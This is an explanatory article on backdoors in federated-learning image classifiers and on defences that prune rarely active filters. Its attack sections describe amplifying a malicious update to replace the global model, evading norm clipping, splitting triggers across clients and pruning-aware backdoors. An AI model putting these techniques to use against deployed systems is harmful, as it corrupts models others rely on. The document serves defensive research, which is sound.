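# Pruning rarely active filters as a defence against backdoors in federated learning

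## Federated learning, backdoors and convolutional filters

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stays with the many people or organisations who hold it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. The photographs and typed messages on phones are useful for training image classifiers and keyboard predictors, but their owners have reason not to send them to a data centre. The participants, called clients, therefore train copies of a shared model, the global model, on their own devices and send only the changes to a coordinating server. The server combines these changes into the next version of the global model.

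In federated learning, a dishonest client can train the model to give wrong outputs when a trigger appears in the input, without the server seeing the data responsible. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) proposes repairing image classifiers damaged in this way by removing, after training, the parts of the network that ordinary images rarely activate.

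### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks some of the clients at random and sends each of them the current global model, which amounts to a long list of numbers, the network's weights. Each chosen client trains the model on its own examples for a few passes, subtracts the weights it received from the weights it ended up with, and returns the difference, its update. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the global model. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, $\omega_t$ stands for the global weights at round $t$, $\Delta\omega^i_{t+1}$ for the update from client $i$, $n_i$ for the number of training examples that client holds, and $\eta$ for a step size. The sums run over the clients chosen for the round:

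$$\omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + \eta \cdot \frac{\sum_i n_i \, \Delta\omega^i_{t+1}}{\sum_i n_i}$$

A client with twice as many examples counts for twice as much. That weighting is a weakness in its own right, since a malicious client can simply overstate $n_i$. Wu and colleagues removed the problem from their experiments by giving every client the same number of examples. They also had all $N$ clients take part in every round, which turns the formula into a plain mean:

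$$\omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta\omega^i_{t+1}$$

With ten clients, the number in many of their experiments, each update moves the global model by a tenth of its own size.

By design, the server never receives the training data. It could inspect the clients' updates instead, but these can reveal private information. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model with at least one weight for each word in its vocabulary. Such a weight changes only if the user typed that word, so the non-zero entries of the update reveal which words the user typed recently. The paper proposes a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation to prevent this. In its simplest form, each pair of clients agrees on a set of random numbers, which one client adds to its update and the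 other subtracts. Each submission then looks like noise to the server, but the random numbers cancel in the sum, which is all the server needs. Google's system design, described in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), includes the protocol as an optional layer of privacy. Secure aggregation also protects attackers, because a server that sees only totals cannot trace a strange update to the client that sent it.

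### Backdoors and how to measure them

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in which a model gives an attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs.

The usual small example of a backdoor uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The attacker copies some images of a 9, alters a few pixels in each copy, labels the copies "1", and trains the network on them together with the originals, still labelled "9". The network learns to classify an unaltered 9 as a 9 and an altered 9 as a 1. Without the originals, it might learn to classify every 9 as a 1, which anyone testing it would notice.

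*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that an attacker can add a reliable backdoor to a network with little effect on its accuracy on clean images. The paper considered a customer who outsources all training to an untrustworthy contractor, rather than federated learning. It used a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger and tested all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, so a customer who checks the model only on clean images will find nothing wrong with it. At most 0.09% of images with the trigger failed to produce the attacker's digit.

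Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that a model under attack classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The attacker wants both to be high, while a defence is meant to lower the attack success rate without reducing clean accuracy.

Papers measure the attack success rate differently. Wu and colleagues add the trigger only to test images of the class under attack, the 9s in the example. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses test images from every class except the target, since a model that classifies a 1 with the trigger as a 1 is correct. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026), a benchmark for federated learning without a central server, reports the highest rate found on any honest client. Percentages from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

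A feature already present in an unaltered photograph can trigger a backdoor. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that labels cars with racing stripes as birds. Wu and colleagues tested their repair on pixel patterns added to images.

### Getting a backdoor through the average

Averaging is some protection by itself. One malicious update among ten shrinks to a tenth of its size, and honest training in later rounds wears away what is left. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker can get round this by amplifying the update. The attacker trains a backdoored model $x$ and submits $N$ times the difference between $x$ and the current global model. If the honest updates roughly cancel one another, as they tend to when training is nearly finished, the server's division by $N$ undoes the amplification:

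$$\omega_{t+1} \approx \omega_t + \frac{1}{N}\cdot N\,(x - \omega_t) = x$$

The attacker's model replaces the global model. In tests, a single attacker selected in a single round raised the backdoor's success rate to 100%.

Early in training the honest updates do not cancel out, so Wu and colleagues replaced $N$ with a smaller adjustable factor. They found the attack needs a larger factor when clients' data are more alike.

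Amplification makes the update conspicuously large. A server that can limit individual updates can scale down any that exceed a fixed size, which is called norm clipping. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) also describes how an attacker can evade clipping by training the backdoor under a constraint tight enough that the update stays within the limit even after amplification. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates wholesale replacement of the model as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. Wu and colleagues set realism aside here and simplified the training rules so that the attack would succeed quickly, because they wanted a thoroughly backdoored model on which to test a repair.

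Xie and colleagues invented the distributed backdoor attack, which splits the trigger among several malicious clients. With four attackers, for example, each marks its training images with a different quarter of the pattern. No client trains on the whole pattern, but the averaging step combines their model updates. At test time the attacker uses the complete pattern. On MNIST, the complete trigger still worked 89% of the time 50 rounds after a one-off distributed attack, compared with 21% when one attacker had trained on the whole pattern.

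### Filters, activations and pruning

The classifiers are convolutional networks. Their basic component is the filter, a small block of weights that the network slides across an image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, then sums the products and a constant. This produces a grid of numbers that are large where the image resembles the pattern in the filter. A convolutional layer contains many filters, and each produces its own grid, called a channel.

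For a batch of images, the output of such a layer has size B × C × H × W, where B is the number of images, C is the number of channels (one per filter), and H and W are the height and width of each grid. For example, the first layer of the MNIST network that Gu and colleagues attacked has 16 filters of 5 × 5 weights, which turn a 28 × 28 image into 16 grids of 24 × 24. An averaging step shrinks these to 12 × 12. The second layer has 32 filters, each spanning all 16 grids (so 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 weights per filter), and its output for a batch of 64 images has size 64 × 32 × 8 × 8.

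A ReLU (rectified linear unit) function follows each convolutional layer. It replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

The papers on this subject often call a filter a "neuron"; this text says "filter" throughout. (Strictly, a neuron is one position in one grid, and all the neurons in a channel share a filter.)

To say how active a filter is, one sums its output over the whole grid and averages that sum over a set of images. Writing $z_{j,k,h,w}$ for the output of filter $k$ at position $(h,w)$ on image $j$, the average activation over $n$ images is

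$$a_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{w=1}^{W} z_{j,k,h,w}$$

*Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning*, the 2022 revision of the method by Wu, Yang and colleagues for the International Conference on Distributed Computing Systems (ICDCS), defines activation as a filter's output after the nonlinear function. A filter is dormant if its average activation on clean inputs is low compared with others in its layer. Summing outputs before ReLU could make an active filter look dormant, because large positive and negative values could cancel. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a sum near zero after ReLU means that the filter produced almost nothing anywhere.

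Pruning a filter sets its weights and bias to zero, so its channel is zero for every image. The other filters keep their weights. Pruning removes everything the filter does for both clean and triggered images, so the defence depends on the claim that backdoors work largely through dormant filters, which the network does not need for clean images.

### Uneven data, and why some defences wait until training is over

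Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every client's share looks like a random draw from one common pool. In federated learning, data are seldom IID because clients collect different things. For example, one person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts. Such data are called non-IID.

To simulate this, Wu and colleagues use what they call a K-label distribution, in which each client holds examples from K of the ten classes, chosen at random. At K = 10, every client has roughly the same mixture of digits. At K = 3, a client might hold only 0s, 4s and 7s. At K = 1, with ten clients, each digit belongs to a single client.

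Uneven data slows honest training. When McMahan and colleagues gave most clients only two digits each, a small convolutional network needed more than 200 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with about 20 when the data was split evenly. Wu and colleagues also found that honest training was slower at K = 3 than at K = 7, while the backdoor took fewer rounds to establish. By the end of training without a defence, clean accuracy and attack success rate were both above 98% at K = 3, 5 and 7. In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues treat K = 3 as the hardest to defend and use it for the experiments that follow.

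Uneven data also make malicious updates hard to recognise. Many defences act during aggregation, when the server compares the incoming updates and discards outliers or gives them less weight. A rule called Krum, for example, keeps the update closest to the majority. This works well when honest updates resemble one another. But an honest client with 0s, 4s and 7s pushes the weights in a different direction from one with 1s, 2s and 9s, and a malicious update can escape detection if it differs no more than theirs do. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) identify the same difficulty for methods that search for outliers in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers.

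Screening also excludes honest clients by mistake. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports a false-positive rate below 10% for its own screening method, compared with 31–32% for the nearest competitor of similar effectiveness. Each wrongful exclusion removes some of the model's training data. In the extreme case of K = 1, expelling one honest client would remove a digit from training altogether.

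The 2020 claim by Wu and colleagues that the best-known screening rules had failed against backdoors now looks too sweeping. When Bouchiha and colleagues ran their attacks in the ordinary setting with a server, three defences, including a variant of Krum, held the attack success rate to about 16–21%, though with others it reached as high as 84%. An attacker who knows the defence does much better. The adaptive attacks in *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) needed only one or two malicious clients out of 20 to break most of the defences tested.

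Repairing the model after training avoids the problem of telling malicious clients from honest ones. Even under secure aggregation, the server holds the finished global model and can look for damage without knowing who caused it. Repair can also follow any earlier screening, and it takes far less work than retraining from scratch. However, the server lacks a trustworthy supply of clean images to show which filters can be removed. The clients have the images, so the server asks them to rank the filters, which means the malicious client can also submit a ranking.

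## Activation measurements and the case for removing dormant filters

Asking clients to rank their filters is worthwhile only if the lowest-ranked filters carry the backdoor. The evidence that they do comes from an earlier, simpler setting in which one party trains the whole model, with no clients or averaging. In that setting, a researcher who knows the trigger can run clean and triggered images through the same network and compare each filter's activations.

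### Filters that fire only for the trigger

When Gu and colleagues plotted the first-layer filters of their backdoored MNIST digit classifiers, some appeared to have specialised in recognising the trigger. They also trained a larger network, which detects American traffic signs, to misread signs bearing a sticker the size of a Post-it note, but found no such filters in its first layer. They attributed this partly to the signs appearing at many sizes and angles, and suggested that the network builds its sticker detector over several layers.

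The last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign network contained filters dedicated to detecting the backdoor trigger, a sticker. The difference between each filter's average activation on clean images and its average on triggered images revealed three groups of filters that were active only when the sticker was present. The sticker did not affect the other filters.

A filter could react to a sticker without influencing the classification, so this doesn't prove that the three groups carry the backdoor. Gu and colleagues provide stronger evidence in a second experiment. They multiplied the weights leading into those filters by a factor $k$, then retrained the network's final layers on clean images of Swedish traffic signs. As $k$ rose from 1 to 100, accuracy on Swedish signs with the sticker fell from 61.6% to 30.8%. Accuracy on signs without the sticker fell about half as far, from 74.9%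 to 59.4%. This smaller fall is hard to explain if clean images never activate these filters, because ReLU would then have held their output at zero however large the multiplier. Clean images probably do activate them slightly, or come close to it.

### The argument from spare capacity

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, turned the observation into a defence. They argue that a backdoored network must have had spare capacity, because it classifies clean images about as well as one without a backdoor despite having learned a second task. The backdoor uses some of that capacity, in filters that the original task does not need and that clean images leave inactive. A defender who has clean images can therefore find the inactive filters without knowing what the trigger looks like, and remove them with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

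The claim about cost is the most secure part, and a line of algebra shows why. Write $z_k(x)$ for the grid of numbers that filter $k$ produces on image $x$, and $V_k$ for the weights that the next layer applies to that grid. Leaving aside any pooling in between, the next layer computes

$$u(x) = c + \sum_k V_k * z_k(x)$$

where $c$ is a constant and $*$ stands for the layer's multiply-and-add operation. Pruning filter $m$ removes the term $V_m * z_m(x)$. If $z_m(x)$ is zero on every clean image, no clean prediction changes.

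Real filters are seldom that quiet, and when a filter is only weakly active, the effect of removing it also depends on $V_m$, since large outgoing weights can make a weak signal matter. An average can also hide rare but strong activations. A filter that outputs 100 on one image in every hundred and 0 on the rest has the same average as a filter that outputs 1 on all of them, but the first may be essential for the few images that activate it. The defender therefore has to check clean accuracy while pruning.

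The weaker step in the argument is the claim that backdoors settle in dormant filters. Spare capacity lets a network learn more than its original task, but the extra behaviour need not settle in unused filters, because training adjusts whichever weights reduce the error, including those of filters already in use. Whether a backdoor sits in dormant filters therefore has to be measured for each attack.

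### Pruning three networks

Liu and colleagues reproduced three published backdoors:

- **Faces.** The network recognises 1,283 people from YouTube images. A particular pair of sunglasses makes it mistake the wearer for a person of the attacker's choosing.
- **Speech.** The network recognises spoken digits. A noise pattern makes it report the next digit up, so that a 3 becomes a 4.
- **Traffic signs.** The network sorts signs into three categories. A Post-it note makes it choose either of the two wrong ones.

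The procedure needs a validation set, a small labelled dataset that the attacker has not touched. Liu and colleagues ran these clean inputs through each network and recorded the average activation of every filter in the last convolutional layer. They then removed that layer's filters in increasing order of average activation, measuring clean accuracy as they went. They pruned only this layer, reasoning that later layers encode features sparsely and that pruning them affects the network's behaviour more.

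Pruning went through roughly three phases. The defender first removed filters that neither clean nor triggered inputs activated, so nothing changed. The next filters removed were those that only triggered inputs activated, and the attack success rate dropped sharply while clean accuracy held. In the last phase, the pruning reached filters that clean inputs used, and the defender stopped when clean accuracy began to fall.

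The backdoor failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's filters were pruned, depending on the task. The defender cannot tell when this happens, because measuring attack success requires the trigger. Clean accuracy is the only signal available, so the defender has to keep pruning until accuracy drops and hope that the backdoor has failed by then.

When Liu and colleagues stopped pruning at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% on face recognition, from 77% to 13% on speech recognition and from 98% to 35% on traffic-sign recognition. The traffic-sign figure stayed higher partly because any wrong answer on a triggered sign counted as a success, which made the attacker's goal easier.

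The results support the argument for removing dormant filters to defend against these attacks, whose designers had no reason to evade pruning. All the networks tested were convolutional networks with ReLU, and Liu and colleagues did not claim that the defence would work on other kinds.

### When clean and triggered inputs share filters

The same paper also tested an attacker who expects pruning. In this pruning-aware attack, the attacker confines the backdoor to filters that clean inputs also use and leaves the rest of the layer as decoys. The decoys are the least active filters, so the defender prunes them first. By the time pruning reaches the filters that carry the backdoor, it is also destroying the network's performance on clean inputs.

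On the face network, about 84% of the filters in the last convolutional layer stayed dormant for both clean and triggered inputs, and both kinds of input activated the same remaining filters. Pruning now lowered clean accuracy first, and the backdoor failed only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. On speech, reducing attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack. On traffic signs, attack success stayed high while clean accuracy fell.

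Before any defence was applied, the pruning-aware backdoor worked as well as the ordinary one on faces and speech, and slightly less well on traffic signs, where its success rate was 90% rather than 99%. However, this attacker controlled all of the training, while a malicious client in federated learning controls only its own updates.

A low average activation on clean inputs is not sufficient evidence that a filter carries a backdoor, because the decoys and the many filters that are inactive on every input also have one. Filters that are highly active on clean inputs can carry backdoors too, and Liu and colleagues pointed out two ways this can happen.

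A backdoor can work by suppressing a filter. For example, the trigger might silence a filter that responds to the red border of a sign, and later layers can use that inactivity as a signal to produce the attacker's chosen output. Because the filter is active on clean images, ranking filters by their activity does not select it for pruning.

A backdoor can also depend on how strongly a filter activates. ReLU sets no upper limit on a filter's output. If a filter produces values up to 5 on clean images and 40 when the trigger is present, the next layer can respond only to values above 5. The filter looks ordinary and useful to the defender, who sees only clean images.

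### Adding fine-tuning

To counter the pruning-aware attack, Liu and colleagues pruned the network and then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on clean data. They called the combination fine-pruning.

Fine-tuning on clean images does not change a backdoor filter that none of those images activate. Training changes a filter's incoming weights in proportion to a gradient, and with ReLU that gradient is zero wherever the filter's output is zero. Pruning removes these dormant filters. If the attacker has instead moved the backdoor into filters that clean images often activate, those images produce gradients there, and fine-tuning can overwrite it.

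The attack success rates for each defence were as follows.

| Task and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

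Combining pruning with fine-tuning never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and it raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 87.3% under the ordinary traffic-sign attack. Liu and colleagues kept the pruning step because an attacker who expected only fine-tuning would do best with the ordinary attack on traffic signs.

Most of the table fits their explanation, but the result for the ordinary attack on faces does not. Fine-tuning alone removed that backdoor completely, which should not have been possible if the sunglasses filters stayed at zero on clean faces. Perhaps some clean faces activated those filters a little, or changes elsewhere in the network were enough to disable the backdoor.

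Liu and colleagues offered no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose, and the researchers could not rule out that, for some weights, training on clean data would never remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning also requires clean labelled data, which only the clients have in federated learning.

### Finding backdoor filters by other means

Later studies examined separately whether a limited set of filters carries the backdoor and whether those filters are the dormant ones. The 2018 experiments had answered both questions together.

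For the first, researchers needed a measure of how strongly a filter reacts to the trigger. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) defines one, called trigger-activated change. With $\delta(x)$ for image $x$ with the trigger added, its value for filter $k$ over $n$ images is

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left\lVert z_k(x_j) - z_k(\delta(x_j)) \right\rVert_2$$

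The double bars denote the length of the difference between the two grids, treated as lists of numbers. Average activation uses only clean inputs. A filter that the trigger suppresses has a high trigger-activated change and may well have a high average activation too. Defenders cannot compute the trigger-activated change because they do not have the trigger, but it is useful for checking whether a defence prunes the right filters.

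Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, examined 12 common attacks and 17 defences, including Fine-Pruning. Many of the attacks use invisible triggers or disguise the features that triggered images produce inside the network, but they still left prominent backdoor filters, which defences that inspect the network's weights could exploit. Xu and colleagues then built Grond, an attack that spreads the backdoor over filters throughout the network, and reported that it withstood pruning and fine-tuning better than any of the 12.

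Attacks differ widely in how concentrated their backdoors are. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured ten attacks on ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the largest trigger-activated change in the last convolutional layer was 413 for an attack that puts the backdoor into a single channel per layer. It was 10.7 for WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, 3.9 for a BadNets-style patch and 2.4 for Grond.

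Tajalli and colleagues also estimated how much each channel influences later layers. Their channel measures agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.50 within a dataset, so a channel can react strongly to the trigger and still have little effect on the model's output. They did not test whether the reactive channels had low activation on clean images, which a defender who ranks channels by activation needs to know.

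In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) measured how much removing each filter increased the network's error on clean images and on triggered images. Removing some filters, which they called hybrid filters, increased both errors. These filters serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task, and they arose without any attacker trying to evade pruning. Li and colleagues also found that backdoor filters usually have larger weights than clean filters of equal importance to the ordinary task, though some advanced attacks produce backdoor filters with small weights.

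The other study, *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (NeurIPS 2022), looked at filter outputs before ReLU. Zheng, Tang and colleagues took the largest value in each filter's grid and plotted its distribution over many images. For most filters, clean and triggered images gave nearly the same bell-shaped curve, but for backdoor filters the two curves had different centres. On this account, the gap between the curves distinguishes a backdoor filter, and the clean curve need not lie near zero.

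A defender without triggered images cannot see the second curve, but training may have left a trace of it. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which record the mean $\tilde\mu$ and standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$ of each filter's output during training. If the training data included triggered images, those records reflect both populations. The defender can compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from clean images alone and measure the mismatch:

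$$D = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

$D$ is zero when the two agree. Zheng and colleagues pruned the filters whose $D$ was far above the average for their layer and did no retraining. On CIFAR-10, with 500 clean images, this left attack success at 7.0% or less for all seven attacks they tried, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

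Fine-Pruning did much worse in these tests, despite using the same 500 images and also fine-tuning the network. It left a blended trigger, a faint picture mixed into the whole image, working 90.9% of the time, even though clean accuracy had dropped from 94.2% to 70.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, even the BadNets patch still worked 99.5% of the time. So these networks contained filters that a defender could remove to disable the backdoor with little loss of accuracy, but low activation on clean images was a poor way of finding them.

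### How reliable are the tests of Fine-Pruning?

Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing Fine-Pruning against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, where it lowered the average attack success rate only from 98.8% to 60.2%. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the average over six attacks fell from 96.7% to 88.6%, and clean accuracy dropped by about nine percentage points.

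Both groups compared Fine-Pruning with their own methods, and their figures for it differ widely even though they used the same dataset, type of network, share of poisoned training images (10%) and number of clean images for the defence. These are the attack success rates each group found on CIFAR-10 after Fine-Pruning, for the attacks both tested.

| Attack | Zheng and colleagues' tests | Li and colleagues' tests |
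|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 3.0% | 25.3% |
| Blended picture | 90.9% | 76.4% |
| Clean-label | 99.4% | 36.4% |
| Input-aware trigger | 16.1% | 39.0% |
| WaNet warping | 1.0% | 69.7% |

(In a clean-label attack, the poisoned training images keep their correct labels. An input-aware trigger differs from image to image.)

The two groups' tests lead to opposite conclusions about whether Fine-Pruning works against WaNet. Differences in how many filters they pruned and how long they fine-tuned may explain much of the gap, and a single percentage for Fine-Pruning means little without those details. Of the five attacks, only the blended-image attack clearly defeated Fine-Pruning in both sets of tests.

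Tests of pruning alone are more informative about dormant filters, because fine-tuning confounds the comparison. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports such a test on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses over time. The attack was clean-label, and its trigger was a change in the timing of the input. The experimenters ranked the neurons in the layer before the output by their firing rate on 2,000 clean samples. They pruned the quietest first and stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by four points, much as Liu and colleagues had.

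Attack success did not change in three of the six combinations of dataset and network. The largest fall was 28 percentage points, with a standard error of 27. The paper's explanation is that a network has to learn a clean-label trigger with the same neurons it uses for clean samples. This is plausible and consistent with the small traces that Tajalli and colleagues measured in the weights after clean-label attacks, but the experiment did not measure how much the two sets of neurons overlap.

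Other recent attacks show the same weakness. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the backdoor becomes active only after the model's owner has it unlearn part of its training data. The active backdoor survived the pruning of low-activation neurons until so many had been removed that clean accuracy fell sharply. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), however, describes a backdoor for AI agents that is designed to use dormant neurons, and leaves open whether pruning would remove it.

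*DF-LoGiT* (2026) tested Fine-Pruning on a vision transformer, an image classifier that uses attention instead of convolutional filters. The neurons that controlled its backdoor were active on clean images, so they were not ranked for early removal. Removing only 3.5% of the hidden neurons that the defence ranked, across all 12 blocks of the network, lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. Liu and colleagues could remove more than two-thirds of the filters in the last convolutional layers they pruned with a similar loss of accuracy.

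## How clients rank filters and the server prunes them

Fine-Pruning needs clean data to find the dormant filters and to decide when to stop removing them. Liu and colleagues could assume the defender has such data because their defender is a customer who outsources training but holds back a validation set from the same distribution as the training data.

A federated server has no clean images with which to measure filter activity. Even if clients agreed to share a few, a malicious client could contribute images containing the trigger, which would activate the backdoor filters and make them look useful.

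The server could instead collect its own images. *FLAIN* (2024), a later defence, uses an auxiliary dataset this way to identify low-activation neurons after training. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) argue in *SCRUB-FL* that a defender cannot assume the server has clean data in a real federated system, although their own method still needs some clean reference samples to preserve ordinary accuracy while it erases the backdoor.

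Images from elsewhere also have to represent the clients' data. Suppose the server's collection of handwritten digits contains no 7s. A filter that responds only to 7s then looks dormant, so the server removes it early. The accuracy check doesn't detect the damage, because the server has no 7s to test.

Wu and colleagues keep the logic of Fine-Pruning but have the clients find the dormant filters. The server then needs only a small validation set, or none if the clients also measure accuracy.

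### From images to ranks

The procedure starts after the last training round, when the server sends the finished global model to every client. All clients receive the same weights, so when two honest clients rank the filters differently, it is because their images differ.

Each client runs its own images through the network without training it, and records the average activation of every filter in the last convolutional layer. This is the sum of the filter's outputs over its grid, averaged over the client's images. For example, if a client had only two images and a filter with a 2 × 2 grid produced 0, 3, 1, 0 on one and 2, 0, 0, 4 on the other, the sums would be 4 and 6 and the average activation would be 5.

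The client then sorts the filters by average activation and ranks them from 1 (least active) to C (most active), where C is the number of filters in the layer. The larger of the two MNIST networks that Wu and colleagues tested has 50 filters in this layer, so each client returns a list of 50 whole numbers. Clients don't need labelled data to rank the filters.

Wu and colleagues have clients send ranks instead of activations because activations could reveal information about their private images. For example, a high average for a filter that responds to 7s suggests that the client has many images of 7s. An attacker could also easily distort the mean activation by sending a false value. If nine honest clients report an average of 0.1 for a backdoor filter and an attacker reports 1,000, the mean is about 100. A false rank has less effect because ranks cannot exceed C.

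The privacy gain is limited because the server can still guess that a client's data includes 7s if the filter for 7s comes near the top of the client's ranking. Wu and colleagues did not measure how much a ranking reveals.

Ranking also discards the size of the gaps between filters' average activations. Averages of 0.01, 0.02 and 40 become ranks 1, 2 and 3. The ranks therefore don't show where the dormant filters end and the useful ones begin, so the server has to locate that point by pruning and testing.

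After ReLU, several filters can have an average activation of exactly zero on one client's images, and the papers give no rule for ranking these ties. A client that numbers the tied filters in the order they appear in the layer will report arbitrary ranks for them. This is harmless if the filters are inactive for every client, but it can matter when one of them is inactive for this client and active for others, because its mean rank then depends partly on its position in the layer. Giving tied filters the average of the ranks they occupy, a standard method in statistics, would solve the problem.

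### Averaging the ranks

The server takes the mean of each filter's rank over the $N$ clients. Writing $R_k^i$ for the rank that client $i$ gives to filter $k$,

$$R_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_k^i$$

The server sorts the filters by $R_k$ and prunes them one after another, starting with the lowest mean rank. The 2020 paper calls this method the ranking vote, and the 2022 revision calls it Rank Aggregation-based Pruning (RAP).

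The server weights model updates by how many images each client has, but it gives every client's ranking equal weight. A ranking from a client with 100 images counts as much as one from a client with 10,000, so an attacker gains nothing here by overstating the size of its dataset. The drawback is that a ranking computed from few images is noisier but gets the same weight.

Each client uses every rank from 1 to C once, so the mean ranks must add up to C(C + 1)/2. In the revised paper, a diagram of the method by Wu and colleagues shows five filters with mean ranks of 3.5, 5.3, 1.6, 4.2 and 2.1, which add up to 16.7 instead of 15. The 5.3 is also impossible, because a mean rank in a layer of five filters cannot be above 5. The numbers are presumably placeholders, but they will confuse anyone who tries to reproduce them.

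Because the server needs only the sum of the ranks, secure aggregation could hide the individual rankings from it. But the server could not then check that a client had used each rank once, so an attacker could submit a rank of 1,000.

### The majority vote

Wu and colleagues also propose a version in which clients reveal less. The server announces a pruning rate $p$, and each client marks that share of the layer's filters for removal, choosing the least active. Its vote on filter $k$ is

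$$V_k^i = \begin{cases} 0 \ (\text{prune}) & \text{if } R_k^i \le pC \\ 1 \ (\text{keep}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the server averages the votes:

$$V_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_k^i$$

The server then prunes filters in increasing order of $V_k$, testing accuracy as it goes.

The name "majority vote" is slightly misleading, because the server can prune a filter without a majority voting against it. The server uses the votes only to rank the filters, and uses an accuracy test to decide how far down the ranking to prune. It can prune a filter that most clients wanted to keep if accuracy holds up, or stop before reaching one that most wanted to prune if accuracy has already fallen.

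The revised paper's formula for the pruning rate $p$ contains an error. It requires each client's votes to average $p$, but a vote of 1 means "keep", so they should average $1 - p$, the share of filters kept. The error makes no difference at a pruning rate of 50%, but at 30%, clients following the formula would mark 70% of the filters for removal.

With ten clients, $V_k$ can take only eleven values (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1), so some of the 50 filters in the MNIST layer must tie. The papers do not specify how to order tied filters.

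The server also has to choose $p$ before it sees any votes. Rates between 30% and 70% worked well in the authors' tests, but a server with a new model and new data may have to try several, and each attempt takes another exchange with the clients. Rank averaging avoids this because a full ranking already contains the votes for every possible rate, which the server could work out by comparing each rank with $pC$. Voting needs the extra rounds because it keeps each client's full ranking private, though a client that answers at many different rates gradually reveals its ranking anyway.

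### An example with three clients and five filters

Suppose three honest clients rank a layer of five filters, A to E. Client 1 has images of 0s, 4s and 7s, client 2 has 1s, 2s and 9s, and client 3 has 3s, 5s and 8s. The table gives each filter's average activation on each client's images, with its rank in brackets. The server sets a pruning rate of 40%, so each client marks two filters for removal. The last column counts the votes to keep each filter.

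| Filter | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Mean rank | Votes to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 (4) | 6.3 (4) | 4.1 (5) | 4.33 | 3 |
| B | 0.2 (2) | 0.4 (3) | 0.1 (1) | 2.00 | 1 |
| C | 9.1 (5) | 0.3 (2) | 0.6 (3) | 3.33 | 2 |
| D | 0.1 (1) | 0.1 (1) | 0.3 (2) | 1.33 | 0 |
| E | 2.4 (3) | 7.8 (5) | 3.0 (4) | 4.00 | 3 |

Filter B has a mean rank of (2 + 3 + 1)/3 = 2. Clients 1 and 3 rank B among their two least active filters and vote to prune it, while client 2 votes to keep B and prune C. The five mean ranks add up to 15, the sum of the ranks 1 to 5.

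Rank averaging gives the pruning order D, B, C, E, A. The vote also puts D, B and C first, in that order, but leaves A and E tied.

Changing the pruning rate can change which filters tie in the vote. At 60%, each client marks three filters for pruning, so B and D receive no votes to keep them, C receives one, E two and A three. This breaks the earlier tie between E and A but creates one between B and D.

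The server prunes filters in order and checks clean accuracy after removing each one. Suppose the model starts at 98.4%. Removing D doesn't change accuracy, and removing B lowers it to 98.1%. The server then removes C, which client 1 needs to recognise 7s, and accuracy drops to 91.6%. The server puts C back and stops, so the repaired model is missing only D and B.

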